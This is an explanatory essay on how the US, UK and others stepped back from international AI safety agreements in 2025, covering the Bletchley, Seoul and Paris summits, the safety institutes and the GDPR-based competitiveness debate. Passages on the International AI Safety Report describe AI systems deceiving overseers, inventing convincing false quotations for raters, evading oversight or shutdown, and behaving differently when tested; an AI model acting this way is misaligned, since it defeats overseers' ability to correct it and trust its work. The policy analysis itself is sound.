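# How the United States and other governments turned away from international AI safety agreements in 2025

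## AI safety as an international subject before Paris

Governments began to address the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence through diplomacy in November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a joint declaration at Bletchley Park in England. Further summits followed in Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. During this period, governments founded public institutes to test AI models and backed a joint scientific report on the risks. In Paris, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing declaration, and the US government then treated safety restrictions as harmful to competitiveness.

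The early summits grew out of the international AI safety framing, the view that severe risks from the most advanced AI are a shared problem that governments should manage together. In 2025, the US government took an innovation-first position, the view that governments should put building and adopting AI ahead of precautionary limits. Few governments have held either view in pure form.

### Frontier AI, alignment and control

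Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write, program and answer scientific questions, whereas older AI systems each did one job. A model that is at the frontier one year may not be the next, because more capable models have been released.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Controllability is the degree to which people can direct an AI system, notice when it goes wrong, and correct or stop it. People might keep a badly aligned system in check by watching it closely, and a well-aligned system might do no harm even if nobody could switch it off. The argument for wanting both is that each can make up for failures of the other. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), from the international technical standards bodies ISO and IEC, treats controllability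 as a spectrum from no external control to direct control, and as something engineers can test. It allows the controller to be "a human or another external agent", which seems to leave room for one machine supervising another.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. The term is less settled than its use by governments suggests. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even authors who discuss the risk at length rarely establish what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people could lose control of something they care about, such as their food supply, if quite ordinary AI disrupted it, without any machine taking charge. That seems a fair point about what people ultimately value, but it is a much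 broader idea than the one diplomats were negotiating over, which concerned AI systems that escape human oversight.

### What binds a government

The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* defines a treaty as a written agreement between states or international organisations, under international law, by which the parties intend to create legal rights and duties. Whether a document is a treaty depends on that intention, not on its title. Diplomats often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they are stating aspirations without accepting obligations, but the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong between Britain and China was a treaty.

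In AI policy, a voluntary commitment is a public promise without legal force, usually made by companies. A binding restriction is a legal limit on developing or deploying AI. Laws can also impose duties that restrict very little. For example, a company that must report its work to the government may still continue that work once it has filed the report.

### Bletchley, November 2023

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, attributed the "substantial risks" of frontier AI to intentional misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It said these models are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what they can do. It expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".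 It also described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature" and therefore best addressed through cooperation between governments. Both the United States and China signed this official statement of AI safety as an international issue.

Those two names are limited evidence of commitment. The governments "affirm", "encourage" and "resolve" throughout the text, but they set no threshold, no deadline for any safeguard and no means of enforcement. They wrote of "issues of control", a softer phrase than "loss of control". They also agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation and that policies might differ with national circumstances. A government that put innovation first could have signed this text with little change to its policies.

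### The Biden order and the safety institutes

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). Using the Defense Production Act, he told the Commerce Department to make developers report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to bring out dangerous behaviour. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report those too. A cluster of exactly that size would take about eleven and a half days at full theoretical speed to reach the training threshold. The order's list of dangerous capabilities included evading human control through deception. Biden also promised in the order to promote safety principles "with other nations, including our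 competitors". The order did not forbid companies to train or release any model, and President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

The safety institutes were the most tangible product of Bletchley. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute on the summit's second day by making an existing government taskforce permanent, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The institute's mission, set out in its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The United States announced at the same summit that it was creating an institute to evaluate the most advanced models, as Privacy Laws & Business reported in *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023). In April 2024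 the two institutes signed what the UK AI Safety Institute called a landmark agreement to test models jointly and share findings and access. The Trump administration later renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The British institute's main weakness was that it could examine only what companies chose to share. Four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to let it test their systems before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had yet to do so, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly cited in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

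### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul summit produced several texts with different signatories, and accounts of it often run them together.

| Text | Date | Who agreed to it | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, with an annexed Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No |
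| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies at first | One company, Zhipu.ai |

In the Statement of Intent, leaders set out their ambition for an international network, centred on the new institutes, to advance the science of AI safety. The ministers went into more detail, and their wording on severe risks was far more exact than Bletchley's. In the full texts, which the Australian government published as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they recognised that such risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" by getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission.

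The ministers also planned to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the British hosts presented this as a first step in a wider push for global standards. The ministers' list leaves out China, Brazil and Ireland, which had joined the Bletchley text, and adds Mexico and New Zealand.

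Sixteen companies made the strongest promise of either summit. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as firms from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below that point, and publish both in a safety framework by the French summit. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not reduce the risk enough.

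Taken literally, that is a promise to stop, but each company set its own threshold and judged for itself whether a model had crossed it, with input from governments only "as appropriate". It could also change its approach later if it explained the change publicly. Some supporters saw the pledge as a beginning. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed it and said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought it helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

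More organisations had joined the commitments by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, according to the update notice on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Many of the signatories published their frameworks on time. Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, observed in *France's AI Action Summit* that none of them presented its framework at the summit.

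### The first International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley had also agreed to support a common account of the science, and Bengio chaired the work. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which was ready for Seoul, described the likelihood of extreme control failures as "highly contentious". The full version, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January 2025, shortly before Paris. Ninety-six experts contributed to it, and they recommended no policies. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) nominated an advisory panel, which included an official of the US Commerce Department and a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

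They defined loss of control as a future scenario in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". They broadly agreed that the systems of the time could not cause this, but they disagreed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because the harm could be so great. Bengio did not say how many held each view.

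Much of the disagreement was about how fast AI would advance. The experts could not rule out that AI would gain the necessary capabilities within several years if it advanced extremely fast, but they thought this unlikely at any slower pace. These capabilities include deceiving people, planning over long periods, breaking into computers and recognising when someone is testing the system. OpenAI's o1, then its newest model, had shown rudimentary versions of several in tests.

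A capable system would also have to use its capabilities against its overseers, either because someone instructed it to or, as experts more commonly worried, because it was misaligned. They had small, concrete examples of misalignment. In one study, people short of time rated an AI system's summaries of texts, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, with invented quotations that the raters thought were real. In another, researchers rewarded a system for picking up a coin in a video game. The coin had always been in the same place, and when they moved it, the system ignored the coin and went to the old spot.

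These experiments show that training can teach a system something other than what its trainers intended, though none of them involved a loss of control. Whether the problem gets worse as systems grow more capable is an open question, and the evidence was mixed. Human feedback had made models much less likely to produce offensive output, for example, but people find it harder to judge a system's work as the tasks become more complex.

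There was also a theoretical argument that a capable system with the wrong goal has reason to avoid oversight, because almost any goal is harder to reach if an overseer may step in. For example, a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once someone has switched it off. But some of the main mathematical versions of this argument falsely assume that every way of generalising from training is equally likely, and nobody can yet directly observe a "goal" inside a general-purpose model. The experts therefore declined to conclude that such behaviour was likely in practice.

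Outcomes ranged as widely as probabilities. Some experts gave credence to human extinction, but Bengio also pointed out that computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet. (The 2026 edition has a stricter definition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) reproduces: regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible".)

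This left governments with what the experts called an evidence dilemma. Early measures might prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for firm evidence could leave too little time to prepare. They added that companies or countries in intense competition could accept larger risks to stay ahead. The dilemma has not eased since. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

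### The legal position when Paris opened

No binding international limit on frontier AI existed when the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. The European Union's AI Act covered only the Union's own market. The American reporting duty had ended three weeks earlier, when Biden's order was revoked. Governments could therefore turn away from the summit process in 2025 without breaking a treaty or giving up a legal obligation.

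The governments that turned away in 2025 rejected a trend toward more detailed international agreements on AI safety. Within seven months, governments had moved from a general phrase about control to a list of the ways a model might escape oversight, and had set Paris as the deadline for proposing shared danger thresholds. It is hard to know how far this would have gone. Bengio expected regulation to follow, but no government had promised to negotiate a treaty, and China had already dropped out of the more detailed text. A year after Paris, Bengio and colleagues reported that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law.

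## The Paris declaration and the governments that refused it

Governments had planned to bring proposals for severe-risk thresholds to Paris. When leaders met there on 10 and 11 February 2025, France and its co-chair India presented a six-paragraph statement that contained no thresholds and was mostly about access to AI, jobs, sustainability and cooperation. About 60 countries and regional bodies, including China, signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The two governments seem to have had quite different objections, though people often treat their refusals as a single event.

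### What the signatories agreed to

The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists six priorities. They are to widen access to AI; make it "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"; encourage innovation without concentrating markets; bring about good effects on work; make AI "sustainable for people and the planet"; and coordinate international governance better. The words "safe, secure and trustworthy" appear twice, each time at the end of a longer list of adjectives, and the statement does not define them.

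Three practical projects accompanied the priorities. Nine countries, including France, India, Germany and Kenya, had founded a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator" to support shared data, models, computing and training. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency, and saw a need for a network of observatories on AI and jobs. Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, called the energy observatory an "important step forward" in Transformer's *Leaked*. Two of the three projects were for collecting information, and none required a government to change a law or a company to test a model.

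The signatories also reaffirmed a commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel, both of which the UN General Assembly had already endorsed. This commitment also had no legal force. The European Commission had told EU governments in November 2024 that any statement from the summit would be non-binding, according to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025).

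The declaration contained almost nothing about frontier AI. Governments had written about "issues of control" and catastrophic harm at Bletchley, but the only risks they named in Paris were to "information integrity", roughly whether people can trust what they read and see. They commended the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. Transformer pointed out that they neither proposed the danger thresholds promised in Seoul nor set out a plan for developing them later. Alistair Knott, a computer scientist in New Zealand, observed in *What happened at the Paris AI Summit* that they did not even mention the International AI Safety Report.

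The Paris declaration gave safety only one short paragraph, but it was not hostile to the subject. It said that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety".

### How France changed the summit

Britain had capped the Bletchley meeting at 100 people from 30 countries. France invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, according to CSIS, and replaced "safety" in the summit's name with "action". The summit's five topics were AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists companies of all sizes and artists among the guests. President Emmanuel Macron also used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI.

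There was a reasonable case for a broader meeting, since most governments have no frontier AI company to regulate and are more immediately concerned with access to the technology. But the size of the meeting made agreement harder. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Davies (2025), in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, that when so many countries draft a text together, the search for a common denominator often produces "a very weak statement, or even platitudes".

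The organisers' view of the risks was also part of the explanation, along with the size of the meeting. Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. The International AI Safety Report described early evidence of misalignment, so her dismissal was stronger than the science supported.

Discussion of severe risk moved to the margins of the summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing as a member of the AI safety community, complained in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that participants had to present emerging threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and that discussion of the report took place in a back room. Knott described a workshop on national safety institutes where speakers called the summit "a wasted opportunity" and wanted AI companies to present their safety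 processes for outside criticism. China's new AI safety organisation held its own event, where invited speakers asked for more cooperation between China and the United States.

### Who signed

The number of signatories varies between sources mainly because they count different things. The Prime Minister of Canada published a list of 60 names, which covers 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. News reports that 60 countries signed, such as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, appear to count the two regional bodies as countries. The Élysée's list of 11 February has 73 numbered lines, but it includes Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, so it names 57 countries. The other 15 lines are bodies such as the UN, the OECD, the university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face.

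CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs, while HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave a total of 64. Late signatures may explain some of the difference, since the Élysée had said more countries might join, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025).

Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, all Bletchley countries, are missing from both lists, as are Britain and the United States. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several other countries from the Bletchley process had refused, but a government missing from a list may have objected or may just never have got round to signing.

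### Britain's reasons

On 11 February a British government spokesperson told the BBC that ministers agreed with much of the declaration but had not signed because it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The prime minister's office also said the text did not reflect British positions on "opportunity and security", as LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* reported.

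Ministers kept giving this explanation for months. Feryal Clark told Parliament in March that Britain had worked closely with the French but could not agree to every part of the text (Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Baroness Twycross repeated the two original complaints almost word for word in a July letter to another member of the House of Lords (Twycross (2025)).

The account was consistent but vague. In April, Baroness Kramer asked which words the government had wanted to remove, and the science minister, Lord Vallance, offered to write to her with "the precise details" (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2025). Twycross's letter three months later did not identify any such words. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. The "harder questions" could have been about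 AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, which would fit the concerns in the Bletchley text, but ministers did not say so.

Taken at face value, the public complaint is that the text was too thin. But an anonymous person close to the British government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive" (*US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*). Both complaints could be true of different parts of the text, but the source did not say which wording was the problem.

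Many observers suspected that Britain was simply following Washington, but the prime minister's office denied it, saying "This isn't about the US". Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British safety institute, had advised that Britain should "strongly consider" declining if the United States was not going to sign. The University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* attributed the refusal partly to strategic alignment with the United States and partly to Britain's existing preference for less precautionary rules than the EU's. The trade body UKAI cautiously welcomed the decision because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

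Some evidence supports the denial. Clark told Parliament that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on cybersecurity, AI's effect on the workforce, and sustainability, which was one of the subjects the Americans had reportedly objected to. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, a newsletter article, claims that Britain signed none of the summit's three statements, but the minister is the more direct source. The Times reported in *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had said the day before the refusal that Britain would go ahead with mandatory AI testing that would cover American companies.

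Both explanations could be partly right. A government with modest objections to a text does itself much less diplomatic harm by refusing it when its largest ally refuses too.

### America's reasons

The United States did not immediately explain its refusal, and Davies wrote later that week that it still had not said exactly why. Accounts of its motive come from anonymous sources, unattributed reporting or inference.

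The best-sourced explanation for the US refusal comes from an anonymous official who was present for talks on the text. The official, who came from a signatory country's delegation, told the Financial Times that the declaration's multilateral language had put the Americans off. One of the declaration's six priorities was to reinforce international cooperation on governance.

The Times reported a second objection, to the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", and wrote, without identifying its source, that the United States had pushed to have such language removed. Transformer had already published a draft dated 30 January and warned that its emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability might keep the Trump administration from signing. The final text is almost identical to that draft. All EU governments had endorsed the wording by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council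 of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025), so France had little room to change it once the summit opened.

The third report is the most relevant to AI safety. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times also reported that the United States had stipulated that the statement must not refer to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The final text has plenty about the environment and the UN, but nothing about existential risk. If the report is right, American officials tried to keep severe risk out of the declaration, and the final text met their demand on this point. The omission should not be attributed to them alone, since the summit's own chief thought such risks were fiction.

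Several news reports, including *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025), explained the refusal by citing Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry. The speech is on the record as American policy, but it doesn't easily explain why the US refused a declaration that imposed no regulations.

A year later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, came closer to confirming the press reports. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that become excuses for bureaucracy and centralisation, and said that Vance had sought to move the conversation in Paris "from safety to opportunity". He did not mention the declaration. His remarks make the reported objections more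 plausible, but they do not prove that those objections decided the US refusal.

### Critics who wanted a stronger text

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, had urged countries not to sign because the text was so vague. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, said the declaration ignored the consensus reached at Bletchley about the risks of smarter-than-human AI. He told Davies that "this weakness led countries not to sign". This explanation roughly fits what Britain said in public, but not the reported American objections, which were all to things the text contained or might have contained.

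Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement the company published. He thought AI systems might match "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. He wanted governments to require companies to be open about their safety plans. He also wanted them to support testing, including by outsiders, for dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and AI systems acting on their own.

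Anthropic already had a safety plan, so the first of those demands would have been less of a burden on it than on a competitor without one. Amodei also put the need for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states first on his list. Vance had the same aim, but Amodei evidently did not think it was a reason to leave out the risks.

The declaration was weak on frontier risk, and it did not satisfy people with more everyday concerns either. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, thought it did not adequately address real-world harms. Galissaire said that on fundamental rights the signatories had "just committed to talking more".

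### The shift in Europe

Macron and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen both signed up to the declaration, but much of what they said in Paris was closer to Vance's position than their signatures suggest. "We will simplify," Macron promised on the first day. He said Europe had to "resynchronise with the rest of the world", according to Gulf Times' *France, EU promise to cut red tape on tech at AI summit*. France had rebuilt Notre-Dame cathedral quickly after a fire by using special, simpler rules, and he wanted the same approach for data centres and for bringing AI products to market. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) concluded that competition had replaced safety as the EU leaders' main focus.

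Von der Leyen spoke right after Vance, who had already left. According to CSIS, she said leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and announced €50 billion on top of the €150 billion that European investors and companies had pledged. She also promised to reduce bureaucracy.

Neither leader rejected regulation. Macron said in his closing address that people would reject AI they could not trust, and von der Leyen said that AI "has to be safe". Their argument was largely that good rules help to sell the product. This argument is much weaker for rare and severe dangers than for faults that customers notice, because a popular product might carry such dangers for years before anything went wrong.

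The European Commission was also withdrawing its proposed AI liability directive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted this as another step backwards in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. The proposal had never become law, and the AI Act remained in place even though European leaders had already changed their tone. The EU was still drafting the act's code of practice for general-purpose models, and RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* found "promising advances" on managing frontier risk in the first drafts.

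When reporters asked on 11 February whether the British government was worried about upsetting France, the prime minister's spokesman cited the government's continuing support for the AI Safety Institute as proof that it took safety seriously. Days later the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The new name fitted the government's complaint about national security. CSIS reported widespread rumours in Paris that the American institute would also drop "safety" from its name.

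The institute did not necessarily test models any less after it changed its name. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the Trump administration would accept a narrow focus on the security of the most advanced models more easily than broad rules for society, and that the British and American institutes should keep testing models together. On that view, calling the work on frontier risk "security" was a way to make it more acceptable and continue it. The law firm Pinsent Masons similarly suggested that the refusal to sign might be more a signal to markets and trade partners than a major change of policy, given that the government had promised legal guardrails for the most powerful systems.

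### What a refusal shows

The declaration said so little about severe risk that whether a government signed it is a poor guide to its views on that risk. China signed in Paris after staying out of the much more specific text in Seoul. Britain refused, although Kyle had said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". France may be the most revealing case, because Macron had been president since before Bletchley and arguably moved further from what was agreed there by hosting and signing the Paris text than Britain did by rejecting it. The British and American governments had both changed since Bletchley, so the leaders who refused in Paris were not going back on commitments they had made themselves.

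Complying with the declaration would have placed no burden on the United States, so American officials must have refused it because they objected to its wording, to the principle of coordinating AI policy internationally, or to what the text might lead to. None of these objections implies that they had examined the risk of losing control of AI and found it small. If they did ask for existential risk to be left out of the text, that shows they did not want to endorse the idea in an international document, but it does not show that they had carefully considered the idea and judged it wrong.

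Britain could have refused the Paris declaration while holding almost any view of AI safety. A better test of its position is whether it passed the law it had promised. In July 2025, Twycross still called that law an "ambition", and her letter gave no date for it.

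## The argument that safety rules cost competitiveness

American officials said little about why they had refused to sign the Paris declaration, but Vice President JD Vance set out the wider case against restricting AI in a fifteen-minute speech to the summit on 11 February 2025. He argued mainly on economic grounds, saying that rules cost money and that a country that imposes too many of them will fall behind. Economists have studied how an earlier European law affected young companies, and their results support Vance's argument much more for small firms than for the few developers that build frontier AI.

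### The speech

According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), Vance began by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He then made four points. First, he said that American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide and that the United States would be the preferred partner of countries that wanted to use it. Second, he said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Third, he said that American AI would be free of ideological bias and would not become a tool of censorship. Fourth, he said that the administration would ensure that AI created jobs for American workers.

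Vance's argument, pieced together from his speech, starts from the view that rules are expensive to follow, especially for small firms. He said that under GDPR, the EU's data protection law, these firms face "endless legal compliance costs" or risk massive fines. Established companies can afford those costs, so he argued that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents". He said that some firms had blocked European users to avoid the rules. If overregulation deterred the rest from taking risks, he warned, the "new industrial revolution" would never come. Meanwhile, he said, authoritarian governments were stealing AI, using it for surveillance and propaganda, and exporting cheap, subsidised technology that gave them a hold over the buyers.

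Vance never quite argued that safety rules in democracies would put authoritarian governments ahead, though he warned other countries against partnering with those governments and promised to keep American chips and AI from them. He came closer in September 2026, when he told reporters that the United States should "regulate smartly" and stay ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026).

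Vance also said the American lead in AI was "no accident", because an open regulatory environment had encouraged companies to experiment and invest, and he promised that the coming AI action plan would avoid an overly precautionary regime. His evidence for the lead was a forecast that more than half of the roughly $700 billion the world would spend on AI in 2028 would go to the United States. The forecast indicates the lead's size but not its cause, and Vance also credited American chip design and algorithms. He said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and he wanted power plants and chip factories instead. A duty to test AI models does not stop anyone from building a power plant, so in this part of the speech safety and growth compete mostly for politicians' attention.

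Vance still asked for "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI instead of strangling it. Richards welcomed the speech on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and favoured a risk-based approach that relies mainly on existing laws.

Near the end of his speech, Vance described holding the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said that such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but can serve liberty in the right ones, and he compared AI to them. He added that safety concerns do not all "go out the window, but focus matters". He thus accepted that AI could be dangerous, but he treated the danger as a matter of who holds it. He did not mention the possibility that people could lose control of AI, or argue that this was unlikely or that engineers could prevent it. He focused on how rules would affect competitiveness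 and said almost nothing about the harms they might prevent.

### What GDPR did to young companies

GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, was a reasonable example for Vance to pick. It required app developers to ask permission before using people's data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and let users see, correct and erase that data, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*.

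Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR had driven out about a third of the available apps and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. ITIF (2022), a Washington think tank on technology policy, puts the fall at 47.2%.

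They then built a structural model, a set of equations for how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, and used it to compare the long-run market with and without GDPR. Under GDPR, app use and consumer surplus (the value users get from apps beyond what they pay) were both about a third lower. Apps that developers never launched explain losses this large better than the apps that disappeared, many of which presumably had few users. It is hard to tell in advance which new apps will become popular, so some of those never launched could have been.

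Within weeks, two Oxford computer scientists disputed part of this. In *Response*, Kollnig and Binns (2022) pointed out that the study had no control group of comparable apps unaffected by GDPR. Without one, any other change in the Play Store in 2018 can look like an effect of the law. They thought the study probably overestimated the number of exits and that other factors might explain them better. Their criticism was about exits, so the fall in new apps may be the firmer result, though it is also a before-and-after comparison.

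Research on venture capital made a better comparison, between young technology companies in Europe and those elsewhere, before and after the law applied. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) made it in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*. The data came from two commercial databases of deals and covered more than two years before GDPR and almost a year after, according to INFORMS, which published the final version. That version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, found that investment in European companies had fallen relative to investment in the United States and the rest of the world, in both the number of deals and the money raised. The effect was strongest for new companies, those that worked with data and those that sold to consumers. It was much weaker between 2016, when the EU enacted the law, and 2018, when it took effect, which makes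 it more likely that the law was the cause.

The size of the effect is less certain. A press release on PR Newswire put it at 26.1% fewer deals a month and 33.8% less money per deal. ITIF (2018), citing the first draft, had reported 18% fewer deals, under a headline that European venture investment had fallen by more than half. These figures describe a gap between Europe and other places rather than a fall from one year to the next. According to MediaPost's *GDPR Chill*, Europe was roughly flat from 2017 to 2018 while the United States and other places gained 50%. If an investor reacted to GDPR by moving a deal from Berlin to Boston, the comparison would count that deal twice, as a European loss and an American gain.

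Wagman disclosed support from an organisation called Data Catalyst. The results cover only the short run, and later work suggests that some of the damage lasted or changed form. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found that established American investors were less likely to back European companies alone or to lead a group of investors. The lead investor usually evaluates the company and organises the deal, so European founders may have lost expertise as well as money.

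Vance, then, had good evidence on small and new firms. A broad law with heavy compliance duties probably reduced the number of new products and the money available for young companies. That doesn't settle whether GDPR was worth it, because Janßen and colleagues left the privacy benefits out of their calculation. European apps did become less intrusive, according to NBER's summary.

### Rules that reach only a few developers

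Many proposed rules for frontier AI apply only to the largest developers, unlike GDPR, which covers a hobbyist with one app as well as Google. The main American example is California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires such developers to publish how they manage severe risks. According to Lawfare, bills of this kind shield smaller labs by setting a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models similarly reserves its heaviest safety duties for the most capable models.

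For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, compliance would take up 1% of revenue only if it cost $5 million a year, enough to pay ten people $500,000 each. For a company with a hundred times the revenue, the same team would cost 0.01% of revenue. A duty to write and publish safety plans seems unlikely to drive companies this large out of the market the way GDPR may have driven out small app developers.

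ITIF pointed out that besides creating paperwork, GDPR reduced what apps could earn, because developers could no longer use personal data as freely. But a duty to disclose safety plans doesn't change how an AI company makes money.

The comparison with GDPR is less reassuring for rules that can delay a release, because GDPR did not make anyone wait for a licence. In June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed mandatory testing for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The testers' fees might be small, but the losses from a delay might not be. If a model is at the frontier for only six months, its developer loses a third of that time by waiting two months for approval. This is probably the strongest version of Vance's claim for large companies, and research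 on GDPR cannot measure it.

Such rules may also affect small firms. Lawfare reports that startups reject the idea that revenue thresholds protect them from higher compliance burdens. They could have several reasons. Many build products on frontier models, so they would also have to wait if the rules delayed a model. Others depend on open models, which anyone can download and modify, and developers may stop publishing those if they are held responsible for what other people do with them. A startup that hopes to grow also has to plan for crossing the threshold.

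Vance's claim about flight from regulated markets is also an odd argument against international agreements in particular. The venture capital studies show Europe falling behind places that had no such law, which is a reason for a country not to regulate alone. That reason becomes weaker as more countries adopt the same rule, because investors have fewer places to go. Someone who shares Vance's view could reply that rival governments would sign and then cheat. That may well be true, but it is a concern about trust and verification that has little to do with the cost of compliance.

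Companies can also face restrictions without a statute, and investors find an official's unpredictable decisions harder to price than a known rule. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Politico report that, by June 2026, some AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation called his ad hoc interventions worse than anything Biden had proposed.

### The regulatory capture argument

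In Paris, Vance raised the issue of regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to keep out competitors. He said that the people who demand the most aggressive regulation very often already have "an incumbent advantage", and that when a massive company asks for a safety rule, politicians should ask whether it would benefit the public or the company.

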